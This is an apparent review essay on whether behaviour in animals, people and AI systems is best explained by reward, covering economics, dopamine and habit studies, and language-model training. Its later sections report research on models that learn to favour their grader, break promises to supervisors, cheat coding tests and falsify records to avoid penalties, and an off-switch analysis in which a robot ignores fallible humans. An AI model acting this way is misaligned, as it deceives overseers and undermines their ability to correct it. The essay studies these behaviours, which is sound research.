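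Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defend the opposite view in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). They hold that saying someone maximises utility describes that person's choices, not their brain or happiness, so evidence about the brain cannot refute an economic model. A reward-first theorist could say the same of reward. This position is reasonable for someone who only wants to predict choices, and the reward can still be tested against new choices. But a theorist who takes this position can no longer claim that the reward explains why the agent acts.

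Daniel Hausman argues in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012) that economists need to treat preferences as states of mind, because choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Romeo kills himself because he thinks Juliet is dead. His choice doesn't reveal that he prefers death to a life with her, since he doesn't know that a life with her is still possible. Similarly, an agent that turns right in the joined corridor may want to reach cell 5 as soon as possible but believe that there is still a wall at the end of cell 1.

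## Evidence from animals and people

A finished record of behaviour isn't enough to separate what an agent wants from what it believes, but an experimenter can change what an animal knows or wants and see what it does next.

### Learning a maze without food

In 1930 Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik ran three groups of rats through a maze, one trial a day. The first group always found food in the goal box and made steadily fewer errors. The second never found food and improved only a little over 17 days, as Macmillan's *Latent Learning* shows. The third found no food for the first ten days and did about as badly as the second. It found food from day 11, and on day 12, after a single trial with food, it performed as well as the first group, according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*.

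If the third group had begun learning only when the food appeared, it should have improved as slowly as the first group. It must have already learned much of the layout, which psychologists call latent learning. A simple temporal difference learner would not catch up so quickly. Suppose food in cell 5 of the corridor is worth 1 and every cell starts with a value of 0. The agent's first run to the food raises the value of cell 4, its second also raises the value of cell 3, and only its third raises the value of cell 2. An agent that already knows how the cells connect can calculate all these values as soon as it finds the food.

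The rats learned without food, but this doesn't mean they had a purpose without reward. Their knowledge made little difference to their behaviour until the goal box contained something they wanted. The corridor agent that learned by wandering was in a similar position. Sutton could accept the result too, since he doesn't explain this kind of learning by reward either. The maze may also have offered some reward before day 11. The rats that were never fed improved slightly, which suggests that they had some reason to reach the end, perhaps that it got them out of the maze.

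The experiment doesn't favour a reward function either. A simple preference for food over an empty box, combined with a map, would explain the rats' sudden improvement just as well as a numerical reward that they were trying to accumulate.

### Dopamine and prediction errors

The best evidence that brains calculate something like this number comes from dopamine, a chemical that some neurons release to influence others. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared the activity of dopamine neurons with the temporal difference error, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s). In the experiments, an animal saw a small light, pressed a lever and received juice. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) calls the result the first demonstration of a neural basis for reinforcement learning.

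Suppose the juice is worth 1, γ = 1, and the animal can't predict when the light will come on. The theory then predicts these errors.

| Situation | δ at the light | δ when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning, juice arrives | 0 | 1 |
| After learning, juice arrives | 1 | 0 |
| After learning, no juice arrives | 1 | −1 |

The neurons followed this pattern, responding strongly to unexpected juice, later responding to the light instead, and firing below their usual rate when expected juice didn't arrive. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* explains how such a signal could drive learning by raising the value of the preceding cue after a positive error and lowering it after a negative one.

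A reward function that only fits an animal's choices does not predict how a neuron will respond when expected juice does not arrive, so the neuron's response is a different kind of evidence.

The signal also seems to follow how much the animal values the juice, not just its volume. *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility* compares two gambles that both yield 0.65 ml on average. Each has two equally likely outcomes, 0.5 or 0.8 ml in the first and 0.1 or 1.2 ml in the second. When the researchers fed the neurons' responses to these outcomes into a temporal difference model, it learned a higher value for the second gamble. This agreed with the utilities they had inferred from the animal's choices. The agreement partly meets Sennesh's demand for quantities that experimenters can measure.

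Later work suggests that the brain learns more than the average reward. In *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (2020), Will Dabney, Zeb Kurth-Nelson and colleagues found that dopamine neurons in mice differ in how large a reward has to be before they respond positively. We would expect this if some neurons learn more from good surprises and others from bad ones. Suppose a reward is 0 or 10 with equal probability. A learner that gives good surprises three times the weight of bad ones settles on a prediction V where 3(10 − V) = V, so V = 7.5. One with the opposite bias settles on 2.5, and a balanced one on 5. A reward of 6 is then below the first prediction but above the other two. Together, the predictions carry information about the spread of rewards that a single average lacks, and a cautious animal could use it.

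### Surprises without reward

Dopamine also responds to surprises that have nothing to do with reward. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) gave 14 rats pairs of neutral cues, in which A always came before B and C before D. They then paired B with food and D with nothing. In a final test, rats with normal brain function went to the food port more during A than during C, although neither cue had come directly before food. They had evidently learned that A leads to B before B was paired with food, much as Tolman and Honzik's rats had learned the maze.

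In the first stage, before any cue had predicted food, dopamine responses to all four cues shrank with repetition, but they shrank faster for B and D, which the rats could predict, than for A and C. When the researchers reversed the order of the cues for five other rats, the responses to B and D immediately recovered. Costa and colleagues conclude that dopamine is a general teaching signal that supports learning about more than reward. The reward findings still stand, but a dopamine response that looks like a prediction error is not by itself evidence of reward.

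Even a perfect reward signal might not be what an animal is trying to maximise. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx (2026) argues that theorists expect reward to both teach the agent and be its ultimate aim. Innate signals from food or injury are simple enough to teach the agent. But if they were also its aim, people would value science and love only as means to more of these signals, and the best life would consist of pressing a button that produced them. If reward is instead the achievement of acquired goals, such as proving a theorem, theorists have to explain how people learn those goals without already having an aim.

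De Font-Reaulx's solution is to treat reward signals as evidence about what is valuable, as light on the retina is evidence about distance. On this view, a person who knows that a button produces misleading evidence has no reason to keep pressing it. This sensibly separates the two roles, and it fits the finding that dopamine drives learning. However, he defines value by its effect on motivation, so we would still need to explain why the mind represents food as valuable and sand as worthless.

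### Learning without stored values

Some researchers keep reward but doubt that animals store values. Bennett, Niv and Langdon (2021), in *Value-free reinforcement learning*, propose policy optimisation as a minimal model of how animals learn from the results of their actions. A learner of this kind adjusts its tendency to take each action directly. In a simple version, the preference for an action it has just taken changes by

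α × R × (1 − π(a))

where α is the learning rate, R is the return that followed and π(a) is the probability the action had. If α = 0.1 and the agent had an even chance of going right, a return of 1 raises its preference for going right by 0.05. A return of 0 changes nothing.

Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, reply that this learner does without values only when it acts. To learn, it needs R, an estimate of the action's value from a single run, even if it discards R afterwards. This is easy to miss in experiments where each choice leads straight to its reward, because the return then equals the immediate reward. In the corridor, moving right from cell 3 earns nothing immediately, so an agent that learned only from immediate rewards would never learn to do it.

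Fox and Loewenstein trace the need for value to the assumption that the animal maximises an expected sum of rewards, and say that critics should question this assumption instead of the algorithm. They are right to focus on the assumption, because policy learning that is "value-free" in Bennett and colleagues' sense still depends on reward. Even conclusive evidence for it would therefore leave reward as the primitive.

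There is some evidence that animals learn policies directly. *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* compares direct policy learning with value learning in nine mice that were learning to collect a reward after a cue. With equal numbers of free parameters, direct policy learning fitted the data significantly better. Artificially changing the mice's dopamine also had several effects that value learning could not explain. A model in which dopamine sets the speed of learning, rather than the error to learn from, predicted these effects. If this is right, the resemblance between dopamine and the prediction error δ is weaker evidence for stored values than it first appeared.

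### Habits from repetition

A more radical proposal leaves reward out of the learning rule altogether. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, return to an older view in which a habit is a direct link between a situation and an action. Each time the animal acts, the strength H of every available action changes by

ΔH = α(a − H)

where a is 1 for the action it took and 0 for the others. With α = 0.1, an action that starts at 0 reaches a strength of 0.65 after ten repetitions, whether or not anything good came of them.

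A second system, which does learn from reward, leads the animal to actions worth repeating. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, describe a simulation in which one action was rewarded half the time and another never was, until the reward rates swapped after 1,000 trials. The reward-based system soon favoured the second action. The habit system favoured the first for much longer, because it could change only once the agent had started choosing the second.

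The term in brackets, a − H, is also a prediction error, but for the agent's own action. It falls from 1 the first time the agent takes the action to 0.35 after ten repetitions. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) reports dopamine activity in mice that behaves like this term.

The mice poked their noses into a central port, heard a burst of tones, and earned a reward by going to one side if most of the tones were high and to the other if most were low. The researchers measured dopamine in two parts of the striatum, a deep brain region that helps select actions. In seven mice, dopamine in the ventral (lower) striatum followed reward prediction errors. In ten mice, dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the recording site, and barely responded to rewards.

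Several tests suggested that the signal in the tail of the striatum was more than a response to movement. It shrank as the mice learned the task, and it was smaller when a mouse repeated the choice it had last made for the same sound. When the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, the same movement produced a larger signal, as it should if the new sound did not yet predict the movement. Giving the mice more or less reward than they expected did not significantly change the signal.

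The researchers then used light to trigger dopamine release in the tail on one side of the brain while mice were choosing. Over a session, the mice became biased towards the opposite side, both in a group of ten given weaker light and in a group of seven given stronger light. The light did not bias the choice during which it came on, so it seems to have made the mice more likely to repeat a response later rather than forcing a movement. The mice also did not seek out a place where they received this stimulation, which suggests it was not rewarding.

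But repetition alone was not enough to learn the task. In Greenstreet and colleagues' simulations, an agent with only the repetition signal kept choosing at random. An agent with only the reward signal learned the task, and one with both signals learned it faster. The mice also seemed to need both. Destroying the tail of the striatum before training made them learn more slowly and reach a lower level of performance. Briefly switching off neurons there had no significant effect early in training, but it affected choices more and more once the mice were above about 65% correct.

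The role of the tail of the striatum is not fully settled, because other laboratories have found that dopamine there also responds to threats such as puffs of air. Greenstreet and colleagues saw such responses in their own mice and suggest that separate groups of neurons may be responsible. If their account is right, an expert mouse can choose correctly using a part of the brain that never learned about reward, but it gained this ability only because reward had guided its earlier choices.

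### Making the food unpleasant

A trained animal acting out of habit can look just like one acting because it wants the reward. Outcome devaluation can distinguish the two. In a typical experiment, a rat first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then removes the lever and makes the rat ill after it eats the food, until it refuses the food even when it doesn't have to work for it. Finally, the rat gets the lever back, but pressing it delivers nothing, so the rat can't learn anything new about what the lever produces. If it presses less than rats that still like the food, it must be taking into account both what the lever used to produce and how much it values that food now.

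Repetition can't explain this change, because the rat has had no chance to practise not pressing. A stored value can't explain it either, since the rat never got food it disliked after pressing the lever. The same distinction explains Tolman and Honzik's result.

| What the animal relies on | When food appears in a familiar maze | When the food becomes unpleasant |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of repeated actions | keeps to its old routes | keeps pressing |
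| Stored value of each action | improves gradually | keeps pressing |
| Knowledge of outcomes and what they are worth now | improves at once | presses less |

When a reward is devalued, rats often press less for it after moderate training but carry on after long training, so psychologists treat insensitivity to devaluation as a mark of habit. Miller and colleagues argue that stored values belong with planning, not with habit, because stored values and planning both involve expected reward and seem to use overlapping brain circuits. But an animal that relied on stored values would also fail the devaluation test, so representing value is not enough for purpose as the test measures it.

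Devaluation also helps with Armstrong and Mindermann's problem that we can't tell how an agent chooses without assuming something about what it likes. Offering the food free gives separate evidence of what the rat likes, though we still have to assume that a rat that refuses food doesn't want it. The experiment can't show that the rat's preference takes the form of a reward, because a ranking that put food above no food before devaluation and below it afterwards would lead to the same behaviour.

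Amitai Shenhav, who helped develop the habit model, doubts that habits account for much of daily life. In a talk described in *The Affective Gradient Hypothesis (Amitai Shenhav)* (Hadi, 2026), he pointed out that even brushing one's teeth involves interruptions and competing aims that nobody could have rehearsed. He proposes that people and animals move towards states they expect to feel better and away from those they expect to feel worse, and that goals emerge from this process.

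This would explain devaluation well, because the thought of the food now feels bad. The philosopher Rosa Cao asked whether a reward-first theorist could call the feeling a reward. Shenhav partly agreed, but said that standard models assume fixed goals and require the value of every possible action in advance, whereas a person only has to consider a few outcomes at a time. That difference is more about how people plan than about what they want. A single scale from bad to good is also close to what Sutton's hypothesis requires.

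### Memory in human learning

People can also appear to be learning from reward prediction errors when they are doing something else. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account of human reward-based learning*, analysed seven datasets with 594 participants. In the main task, people learned by trial and error which of three keys went with each picture. They learned two to six pictures at a time, so Collins could see what happened when there was too much to hold in working memory, the small store for keeping things in mind briefly.

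Each picture had two wrong keys. If people learn from reward prediction errors, then the more often they have tried one wrong key, the more they should avoid it in favour of the other. With two or three pictures, people did avoid their earlier mistakes. With sets of six, they did not in four of the five datasets that included them. In two of the datasets, when people made errors late in learning, they even tended to press the wrong key they had already pressed more often.

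The model that fitted best combined working memory with a slow process that strengthens whichever key the person presses, right or wrong. The slow process performs at chance by itself, but working memory leads people to press the right keys often enough for the slow process to learn them, so the combination can look like reinforcement learning. Collins found the same in a version with 34 participants where the feedback was sometimes misleading.

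As in the mouse results, repetition here preserves choices that something else selected. The account still includes a standard of success, because working memory uses the words "correct" and "incorrect", and the instructions told people to aim for "correct". Collins doesn't rule out reward prediction errors in other tasks. A model with all three processes could reproduce the pattern of mistakes, although it fitted less well overall. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* reports experiments that do support stored values in people, alongside a tendency to choose whole sequences of actions at once.

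In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) also looked for the limits of standard models. They asked 862 people to choose repeatedly among four options whose payoffs drifted between 1 and 100 points. The best standard model predicted 60.6% of choices by people it had not been fitted to, compared with 25% for guessing. Replacing its equations with neural networks that could learn any update rule raised this only to 60.8%, but a network with a free-form memory of past trials reached 68.3%.

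The standard equations were therefore about as good as any others of their kind, but people remember more than a running value for each option. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* suggests one way this could work. When people choose an option, they seem to replace its old value with the latest payoff instead of averaging the two. Both studies challenge a theory of how people learn to get points, but neither shows that people were indifferent to points.

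### How much does reward explain?

At the end of the debate series on reinforcement learning in January 2026, six researchers estimated how much biological behaviour the standard theory explains. According to Sensorimotor AI, their estimates ranged from about 10% to 30%. Eli Sennesh and Fritz Sommer said 10%, Anne Collins 10–20%, Niels Leadholm 20% and Thomas Ringstrom 20–30%. Adam Lowet, who had defended reinforcement learning, also gave an estimate at the low end.

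These figures are opinions, and nobody said how to count behaviour to check them. Walking to a shop could count as one purposeful act or as a thousand steps that need no reward to explain them. Lowet seemed to be counting the second way when he said that he isn't always practising his tennis serve and is sometimes just walking. He also pointed out that the basal ganglia, the brain structures most associated with reinforcement learning, make up only 1.5% of the human brain by volume. But volume is poor evidence of importance, since the hypothalamus is even smaller and regulates hunger, thirst and body temperature.

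Other reasons concerned what the theory leaves out. Leadholm thinks mammals depend mainly on structured models of the world, which they learn without reward, by moving and sensing. Ringstrom gave reinforcement learning no chance of explaining how someone decides to move to a new city and start a new career, because the person has to invent the goal. Collins warned that engineers, psychologists and neuroscientists mean somewhat different things by "reinforcement learning", so the six may have been estimating different quantities.

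Sennesh pointed out that in most of the experiments described here, the researchers choose the goal in advance. They train a monkey to look left or right for juice, for example, and tend to dismiss anything else it does as misbehaviour. The same is true of experiments in which mice choose between two ports or people press keys for points. Such experiments can show how an animal pursues a goal it has been given, but not how it comes to have goals of its own. Lowet agreed that this is a gap and said that nobody has yet devised an experiment to study the question in animals.

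## Evidence from AI systems, and what it means for alignment

Researchers have a better chance of seeing where goals come from in language models than in laboratory animals, because developers choose the training that shapes a model's goals and can save copies of the model during training.

### Goals learned from text

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of text. At this stage, nobody rewards it for completing a task. Yet if asked to plan a journey or argue for a point of view, the model will produce text that largely serves that purpose.

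This is probably because text is largely a record of people pursuing purposes. A sequence model of corridor histories moves right more often when asked for histories that end in cell 5. Similarly, a prompt that expresses an aim leads a language model to write what a person with that aim would write. Sutton may be right that predicting text is not a substantive goal, but a model with no goal of its own can still reproduce the behaviour of people who have one. If a program passes the text to a web browser, that behaviour also affects the world.

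Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, used training to make a prompted goal persist without the prompt. They told gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to act on behalf of the user, OpenAI's leadership or the grader, which is the automated process that scores a model's outputs. They kept the runs in which it did so, had it rewrite its reasoning to leave out the instruction, and trained a copy for each party to imitate the results. Without the instruction, the copies mostly favoured the party they were trained to serve, but the copy trained to please users slightly favoured the grader in three of four tests.

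Imitation can therefore give a model a default purpose. But gpt-oss-120b had already been trained with reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't show what training on text alone would do.

Developers now train most models with reinforcement learning after the text stage, for example by rewarding code that passes its tests. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) follows the company's o3 model through part of this stage, before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of the model's responses mentioning that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although its training included no such tasks. Its reasoning also referred more to what the environment "rewards", and it more often searched its surroundings for a grading program. In one test, this kind of reasoning increased while total reasoning stayed about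 the same. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found the same trend in newer models.

The model had presumably learned from text what a grader was. Reinforcement learning seems to have added a tendency to reason about graders, because doing so helped the model score well.

### The reward inside a prediction

One can also describe a language model's behaviour as a reward without finding anything reward-like inside it. Developers often train a model π to earn a high reward r without moving too far from a reference model π₀. If β sets how strongly they penalise such movement, the best policy gives reply y to prompt x the probability

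π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β ln [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β ln Z(x)

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used this in *Direct Preference Optimization*, a method that trains a model directly on people's choices between pairs of replies. The last term is the same for every reply to a given prompt, so it cancels in a comparison of two replies. The model's own probabilities can then replace the reward, without a separate reward model.

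Suppose training changes the probabilities of two replies from 0.01 each to 0.02 and 0.005. With β = 1, the first reply's reward is ln 4 ≈ 1.39 higher than the second's, which implies that people prefer it 80% of the time. With β = 0.1, the difference is 0.139 and people prefer it 53% of the time. The model behaves the same way in both cases, so inferring the strength of the preference requires knowing β, just as it requires knowing the temperature of a Boltzmann agent.

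Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, derive a reward without using any preferences. They treat writing as a sequence of decisions in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. As *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) points out, everything in this description is well defined except the reward. Before choosing a token, a language model gives every possible token a raw score. Li and colleagues prove that these scores solve an inverse reinforcement learning problem if one reads them as action values. The reward for each token is then

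r(s, a) = α ln π(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′)

where α is a temperature and V(s) is a soft maximum of the scores in state s. Without discounting, this is the form that Cao and colleagues proved for every reward consistent with a Boltzmann policy, so the model's probabilities don't single it out. Over a whole reply, however, the values in between cancel, which leaves

total reward = α ln π(reply | prompt) + V(prompt)

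The reward therefore ranks replies to a prompt by the probability the model assigns them. Treating this ranking as a measure of quality assumes that the training text came from near-experts, an assumption that *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) states explicitly. A misconception that is more common than the truth may receive a higher reward. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on its own reward could amplify its biases.

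The reward still works surprisingly well. On a benchmark of choosing the better of two replies, a general model with 7 billion parameters was right 70.2% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the best of four specially trained reward models. Reinforcement learning on this reward also raised a mathematics model's average score on five benchmarks from 33.0 to 38.8. Li and colleagues prove that this training reduces the build-up of errors that affects imitation. When a reply doubles in length, the guaranteed limit on the model's shortfall quadruples for an imitator but only doubles for the retrained model.

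Maximising this reward pushes a model towards replies to which it already assigns high probability. The improvement in mathematics therefore came from better use of what the model had already learned, not from new information about which answers were right. Retraining this way also works only once, because the retrained model is already optimal for its own reward.

*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) builds the connection into training by adding a term to next-token prediction that makes the values of successive tokens consistent with one another.

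The reward also changes with the prompt. When prompted to judge as an academic would, Li and colleagues' model agreed with academic preferences 77% of the time. When given instructions about literature and art, it agreed with those preferences only 32% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. The same learned weights can yield opposing rewards, so a reward extracted under one prompt does not describe a fixed purpose of the model.

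### Recovering a reward that researchers chose

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tested whether inverse reinforcement learning can recover a known reward used to train a language model. They trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, using a reward for avoiding toxic language. They then treated each model's non-toxic outputs as expert demonstrations and compared them with toxic text. The recovered reward was a weighted sum of features from the model's internal representation of a sentence. The fitting process penalised this reward more heavily when it ranked a toxic sentence above a non-toxic one.

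The recovered rewards correctly classified 84.2% of test sentences for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger one. When Joselowitz and colleagues retrained the models with these rewards, the smaller model's chance of producing toxic text fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, slightly below the 6.7% reached with the original reward.

These results are good evidence that the method can produce a useful reward, but weaker evidence that it can discover an unknown purpose. The researchers paired toxic with non-toxic text, so they had already specified the difference the method had to find. The original reward also hardly affected the larger model, and its chance of toxic output fell only from 23.7% to 22.2%. The high accuracy for that model therefore probably comes more from the labelled examples than from the goal the model had learned. Behaviour did matter for the smaller model, since accuracy dropped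 to 50% when its original training had gone badly.

The method also found many rewards that worked about equally well. Among eight such rewards for the smaller model, some mainly penalised toxic sentences while others mainly rewarded harmless ones. Joselowitz and colleagues see this variety as a strength because a developer can choose the version that suits the task. But an auditor can't conclude that a recovered reward is the one the model learned from just because it is accurate.

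### Does a model come to want its reward?

Even the exact reward function used in training might not describe a trained model's goals. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward strengthens the thoughts and actions that led to it, which need not include thoughts about reward. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. The robot's decisions are about rubbish, so the reward strengthens its tendency to notice rubbish and pick it up. If the robot later learns about the button, its training has given it no reason to press the button.

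Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably takes reward without completing the task rather than completing the task without reward. Suppose an agent in the corridor earns 1 for each step it spends in cell 5 and can earn 100 by pressing a button in cell 1. An agent that calculates values from a complete map will go to the button. An agent that learned to go right before it ever pressed the button will stay in cell 5, because no reward has strengthened its tendency to go left. The theorems that guarantee an optimal policy typically assume that the agent tries everything often enough, which no agent in a dangerous world could do safely. In 2023 Turner added that the essay concerns methods that adjust an agent's tendencies directly, without a model of the world.

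The essay also claims that a reward is better understood as a tool for shaping an agent than as a statement of what is good. Some of Yang's experiments illustrate this, since the same scores had different effects depending on how the learning method used them. An agent had to steer through gaps in a series of barriers, and a score at each step measured how well it followed a principle of safe steering. When each score adjusted only the action just before it, the agent reached 90% success after about 4,000 steps and passed near the middle of the gaps. Another agent, which accumulated the same scores as an ordinary reward, needed about 20,000 steps and passed close to the edges.

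Critics of the first claim argue that training should eventually favour a policy of doing whatever earns reward over a policy of completing the task, because the reward-seeking policy does at least as well in training and does better whenever the grader makes a mistake. Turner replies that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that care about nothing else. Selection for reward also selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in the room, training can't distinguish between agents that want reward, agents that want the goal and agents that like red.

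This reply is convincing as long as a model is rewarded exactly when it does the task. That often isn't the case in programming, where a model can pass a flawed test without solving the problem. Thinking about the test then earns more reward than thinking about the problem, so by Turner's own account reward should strengthen thinking about the test.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

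Højmark and colleagues used a method similar to outcome devaluation to test whether this happens. They changed a model's beliefs about what its grader rewards and checked whether its behaviour changed too.

They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another, and in the other copy's documents the preferences were reversed. If f is one of the styles, the measure is

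gap = rate of f when the grader prefers it − rate of f when the users prefer it

The second party is necessary because a model might infer that users like whatever the grader likes, and adopt the style to please the users. Giving the grader and the users conflicting preferences removes this explanation. Højmark and colleagues also replaced the users with OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law.

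They applied the method to four saved copies of o3 from the same stage of its training, before safety training. On average over 14 coding tests, the later copies followed the grader more than the earlier ones. The model's behaviour changed much less in conflicts between the other parties, so it had not simply become more responsive to what it read about authorities.

In a further test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to complete its task. A late copy broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completing tasks and the leadership wants honesty, and 9% of the time with the preferences reversed. For an early copy, the figures were 40% and 24%.

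This is much stronger evidence about purpose than a record of successful tasks, because a model whose goal is to please its grader and one whose goal is to do the job properly behave alike when the grader rewards good work. It also counts against any general claim that reinforcement learning produces agents that don't have reward as a goal. By Turner's definition, the late copy behaved much like a reward optimiser in this test.

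The result is still compatible with the mechanism Turner describes. Turner writes that an agent that already makes decisions by thinking about reward will do so more after being rewarded, and that training on a broad mix of tasks could encourage this because all of them involve reward. Turner leaves open what would happen to a model first trained on text. A language model trained on text about graders and then on thousands of graded tasks seems a likely exception to the essay's main conclusion.

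Højmark and colleagues also do not claim to know whether the model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Their measure would give the same result in either case.

### Cheating and wanting reward

Reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what the designer intended, is less direct evidence of the model's goals. A model that has learned to skip difficult tests may do so from habit, without taking its score into account.

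Højmark and colleagues applied their method to two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. The gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b but only from 2 to 15 in Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Learning to cheat therefore seems to make models favour the grader more, but by very different amounts. A shorter version of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), notes that the difference fits Redwood's impression of how thoroughly each model had learned to cheat.

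Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, as training went on, its Claude Fable 5 model increasingly represented how easy an environment was to exploit. When Anthropic suppressed the model's representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training. The grader representation was therefore helping to produce the behaviour, and no reward inferred from behaviour alone could have shown this.

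A model can also learn to act against values that its developers have taught it. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained a model to follow a constitution that prohibited gaming evaluations. When they rewarded it for cheating on coding tasks, it learned to cheat. It still cheated less than the original model on quite different tasks, so the earlier training had some lasting effect. In a separate experiment that rewarded it for breaking another rule, the model usually argued that the rule didn't apply, whereas the original model often gave no justification, so the trained model kept professing its principles more than it obeyed them.

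Safety training after this stage can help, but its effect on purpose is hard to judge. In one test that Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe, o3 could falsify records to avoid a penalty. Between the late copy and the released model, the rate of falsification and similar misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The researchers can't yet tell whether the model was thinking about oversight less or just mentioning it less. In another test, which gave the model a reason to underperform deliberately, both reasoning about oversight and misbehaviour became more common.

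### Inferring what people want

Even if developers could reliably give an AI system the objective they chose, they would still have to find one that serves people whose wishes they don't fully know. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, one of the originators of inverse reinforcement learning, proposes that a machine should aim to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain about what they are, and learn about them from human behaviour.

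*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2016) turns this proposal into a game. A person and a robot share a reward, but only the person knows it. In one example, a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

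If θ = 0.49, a person working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each is worth only 1. But the robot would then infer that they prefer staples and make 90 more, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If the person makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, and the total is 51. The person does better by giving up 0.02 at first to teach the robot. A robot that assumed the person was acting optimally on their own, as ordinary inverse reinforcement learning does, would misinterpret that choice.

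Uncertainty about what a person wants can also give a robot a reason to let that person switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Russell and others consider a robot that can act, switch itself off or let a person decide. Acting has a value U to the person, which the robot doesn't know, and switching off has a value of 0. If the person always decides correctly, letting them decide has an expected value of E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than the expected value of acting at once, E[U].

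Suppose U is 10 with a probability of 0.6 and −10 with a probability of 0.4. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and letting a perfect judge decide is worth 6. But if the person decides correctly with probability q, waiting is worth 10q − 4, so the robot does better by ignoring anyone who is right less than 60% of the time. It also gains nothing by waiting if it is certain that U is positive. The safety of this approach therefore depends on whether the robot has a good model of how people make mistakes, and it can't learn that model from behaviour alone.

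Some of a person's preferences can be inferred even without a record of anyone's actions. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, imagine a robot entering a room where someone has been living. If a vase is still intact in the middle of the floor, the person has probably been taking care not to break it. Suppose the vase would have survived with probability 0.9 if the person cared about it and 0.1 if they didn't. A robot that started with even odds should now be 90% sure that they care.

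In simulations, a robot that reasoned this way learned to walk around the vase. But when the vase stood somewhere the person had no reason to go, it would have survived whether or not the person cared about it, so the robot learned nothing from finding it intact and would break it. The robot also needed a model of the room and of how the person could have acted in it.

### Mistaking a means for an end

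A robot assistant can also go wrong by inferring too much reward from a choice. If Alice picks vegetables over ice cream, she may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. The assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how much harm an assistant can do by confusing these two motives.

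Common methods of learning from people's choices can lead to this confusion. They show someone two short pieces of history and assume that the person prefers the one with more reward. In practice, people also consider where each piece leads. A person might prefer a piece that contains no reward because it ends one step from a large one. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge single steps in this way, and the comparisons connect all the states, the method learns the value of each state in place of its reward.

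Their main example has three states. In the first, nothing happens, and an agent that tries to leave succeeds on a small fraction ε of its attempts. When it succeeds, it enters an intermediate state with a reward of −1 per step. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, which gives a reward of M and returns it to the first state.

Suppose ε = 0.01 and M = 1,000. An agent that always moves on earns an average of 9.8 per step. The intermediate state is worth about 979 more than the first state, because the goal is only one step away. Now suppose the learned reward is 98% true reward and 2% value.

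| | True reward per step | Learned reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Always moving on | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| Staying in the intermediate state | −1 | 18.6 |

The agent stays in the intermediate state forever, which is the worst it can do, because it receives part of the state's value again at every step. Potential shaping avoids this because an agent that stays still doesn't keep collecting the potential.

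Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem wherever the agent can rarely return to the goal but can easily stay close to it. Their example is an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent had to get past a ladder to collect a key. The agent learned its reward from people's judgements and stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely.

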